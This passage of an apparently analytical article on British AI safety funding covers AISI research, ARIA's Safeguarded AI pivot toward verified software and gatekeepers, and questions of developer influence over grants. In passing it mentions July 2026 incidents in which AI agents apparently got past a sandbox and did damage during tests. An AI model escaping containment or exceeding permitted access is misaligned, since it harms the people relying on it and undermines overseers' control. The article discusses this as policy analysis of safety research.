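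The institute has also paid for research on forecasting. In 2024 it funded the research group Epoch AI to interview AI researchers about when AI might automate their own work and how to test for the necessary abilities. According to AISI, the researchers' predictions differed. The automation of AI research was the main worry in the directors' letter to the prime minister two years later.

More of the published findings come from the institute's own staff. In October 2026 they reported on an attempt to decide in advance what a model would be unable to do. The method is to remove hazardous material from the pre-training data so that the model never learns from it. AISI found that this was effective and selective in open-weight protein models, but that the protection might not survive fine-tuning. A developer could therefore have a fairly good idea of what its own version can't do, but couldn't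 promise the same about a version that someone else has trained further.

The staff have also made measurement cheaper with a tool called optstop, which keeps running a test while the result is uncertain and stops once it is precise enough. To measure a success rate to within 5 percentage points (at 95% confidence), a tester needs about 385 independent runs if the model passes half the time, but only about 140 if it passes 90% of the time. The money saved by not giving every task 385 runs could pay for more of the repeated runs that show how much an agent's behaviour varies.

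### A research programme that AI overtook

Britain's largest public investment in this area is the Safeguarded AI programme, run by a different body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA puts the programme's budget at £59m. David Dalrymple designed it to put into practice the case for mathematical guarantees he made in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, on which he was lead author.

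The original plan relied on a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act in a critical setting, such as an energy network, only after checking a proof that the action was safe. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that a successful demonstration was also meant to build agreement that powerful AI should always work behind such a gatekeeper. ARIA set aside £18m for a non-profit to develop the specialised machine learning the plan required.

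It cancelled that part in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He now expected ordinary models to soon have many of the abilities the £18m was supposed to produce, and thought he would probably have rejected all the applicants anyway. They decided to cancel after a colleague asked why they didn't just stop.

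ARIA deserves some credit for this, since public bodies often find it hard to cancel a programme they have announced. But the case also illustrates the problem the research is meant to solve, because an AI safety expert with a large budget and strong reasons to forecast accurately underestimated what models would be able to do within about two years.

ARIA then dropped a planned round of projects on physical systems, partly because it no longer expected dangerous AI to stay out of public reach. A gatekeeper protects people much less if they can get an equally powerful model without one. Ammann, who took over as director, also says that early international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

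The programme now concentrates on tools that let AI agents write software together with a proof that it works as specified. ARIA is spending £22m on eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to securing code on millions of Android devices. Innovate UK Business Connect advertised further awards of £2.5m to £3.5m per team, with a deadline at the end of October 2026.

HACMS, a project funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, provides good evidence that the basic approach can work. It tested whether formally verified software could resist attackers, and according to Dalrymple, it showed a decade ago that such software could be made "meaningfully secure". Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, now runs ARIA. The new question is whether AI can verify software much faster and on much larger systems.

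Proofs would have helped with only some of the incidents of July 2026. A properly verified barrier might have contained OpenAI's agents. At the UK institute, a proof that the sandbox worked as specified would have made no difference, because the specification allowed internet access. Ammann recognises the general problem, and says that as AI takes over the work of proving, people have to concentrate on checking the specifications and assumptions.

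ARIA's programme has therefore moved away from making AI systems themselves predictable. If it succeeds, hospitals and power companies will have software that is harder to attack, however the next model behaves. This approach is quite close to the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, and people can benefit from it even if nobody correctly forecasts a model's abilities.

Researchers in other countries are trying to agree on what to study. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (lead writers Casper and Mindermann, 2026) is a report associated with a scientific meeting in May. Its steering committee included members from Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Lab, Berkeley, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They took part as individuals, so the report doesn't commit any government to provide funding.

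### Where the institute now sees the gaps

AISI set out its current priorities on 12 October 2026 in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). It said that rapid progress had outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk and oversee their systems, and that risks were "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, also places the gaps in training and evaluation cycles.

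This is a significant change of emphasis for a body known for testing models shortly before release. It fits the events of the summer, when agents did their worst damage during tests, and the directors' warning about companies using AI to build their next models, because a test just before release comes too late in both cases.

AISI wants to work with developers on practices that could later become formal standards, as part of a commitment the prime minister made at the United Nations in September. A standard for monitoring agents during training, for instance, could spread fairly quickly if the five or so frontier developers agreed to it. AISI isn't asking for the power to impose requirements, so a developer that disagreed with a standard could ignore it.

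The statement also shows the limits of research grants. A professor with £450,000 can study how training works on small models but can't watch a frontier developer's training run. The research most directly relevant to these gaps needs that kind of access, which funding alone doesn't provide.

### Is the money too little?

The sums are small by industry standards. The Alignment Project's £27m would pay for less than a twentieth of a $1 billion training run, which Bengio and colleagues expect by 2027. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, called alignment "under-resourced" when the project began and said that progress was too slow compared with the pace of AI development, Computer Weekly reported.

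But comparing the two budgets is a bit misleading, because developers spend most of their money on chips and electricity, while a mathematician mainly needs a salary. If a researcher costs £100,000 a year, £27m pays for 90 people for three years, which is a substantial addition to a small field. A useful theorem or testing method can also help every developer, including those that spent nothing on it.

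This reply works better for theory than for experiments. Schreiber and Goldstein found that small models may be a poor guide to how fine-tuning affects large ones, so some of the most important effects may not appear in any model a university can afford to train. The Alignment Project partly addresses this by offering computing power as well as cash, though some of that support comes from the developers.

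Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) argue in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute should avoid becoming a research funder, because it could easily overstretch its technical staff, who are its most valuable asset. They would still have it set research priorities with ARIA on subjects such as tracing what agents do.

The burden is probably manageable, since spending two days with each of the 101 shortlisted teams would have taken the staff about one person-year. Grants also have an advantage over testing, because the research they fund depends less on access to new models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that in September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. A longer interruption would have stopped much of its pre-release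 testing, but the mathematicians could have continued their work.

### Should developers help to pay for it?

OpenAI's £5.6m is about 21% of the Alignment Project's funding, and Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic support it too. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) linked the new money to "questions over digital sovereignty". A more specific worry is that the companies could influence which questions researchers ask. They have much more interest in research that makes their products more obedient than in research that might show a product is too risky to sell. Even if nobody rejects a proposal, researchers who depend on a company's computing credits may avoid subjects that would annoy it.

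The UK government quoted Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research, who gave a good reason for the donation: the field needs "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". Fairness is another reason. Developers create much of the risk, so taxpayers shouldn't have to pay for all the research on it.

The selection process offers some protection against company influence. According to AISI, its staff drew up the shortlist, and the reviewers and the moderation board judged the full proposals. AISI mentions no role for the companies. However, the project's website says that the "coalition of funders" may consider larger projects in future, which suggests that the companies could have some say in those.

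Advisers, as well as companies, could have conflicts of interest. Bengio sits on the project's advisory board, and LawZero, which he founded, received one of its grants. He is among the best-known researchers in the field, so LawZero may have easily earned the grant on merit. The institute could resolve the question by publishing who assessed each proposal and who recused themselves.

It could do the same for the companies by publishing any conditions attached to their money and keeping their staff out of the selection. A compulsory levy on frontier developers would go further, because a company could not withdraw its contribution after an embarrassing result. Five developers could replace OpenAI's £5.6m by paying £1.12m each, which is very little for companies of that size. But a levy would need legislation, whereas the researchers already have OpenAI's money.
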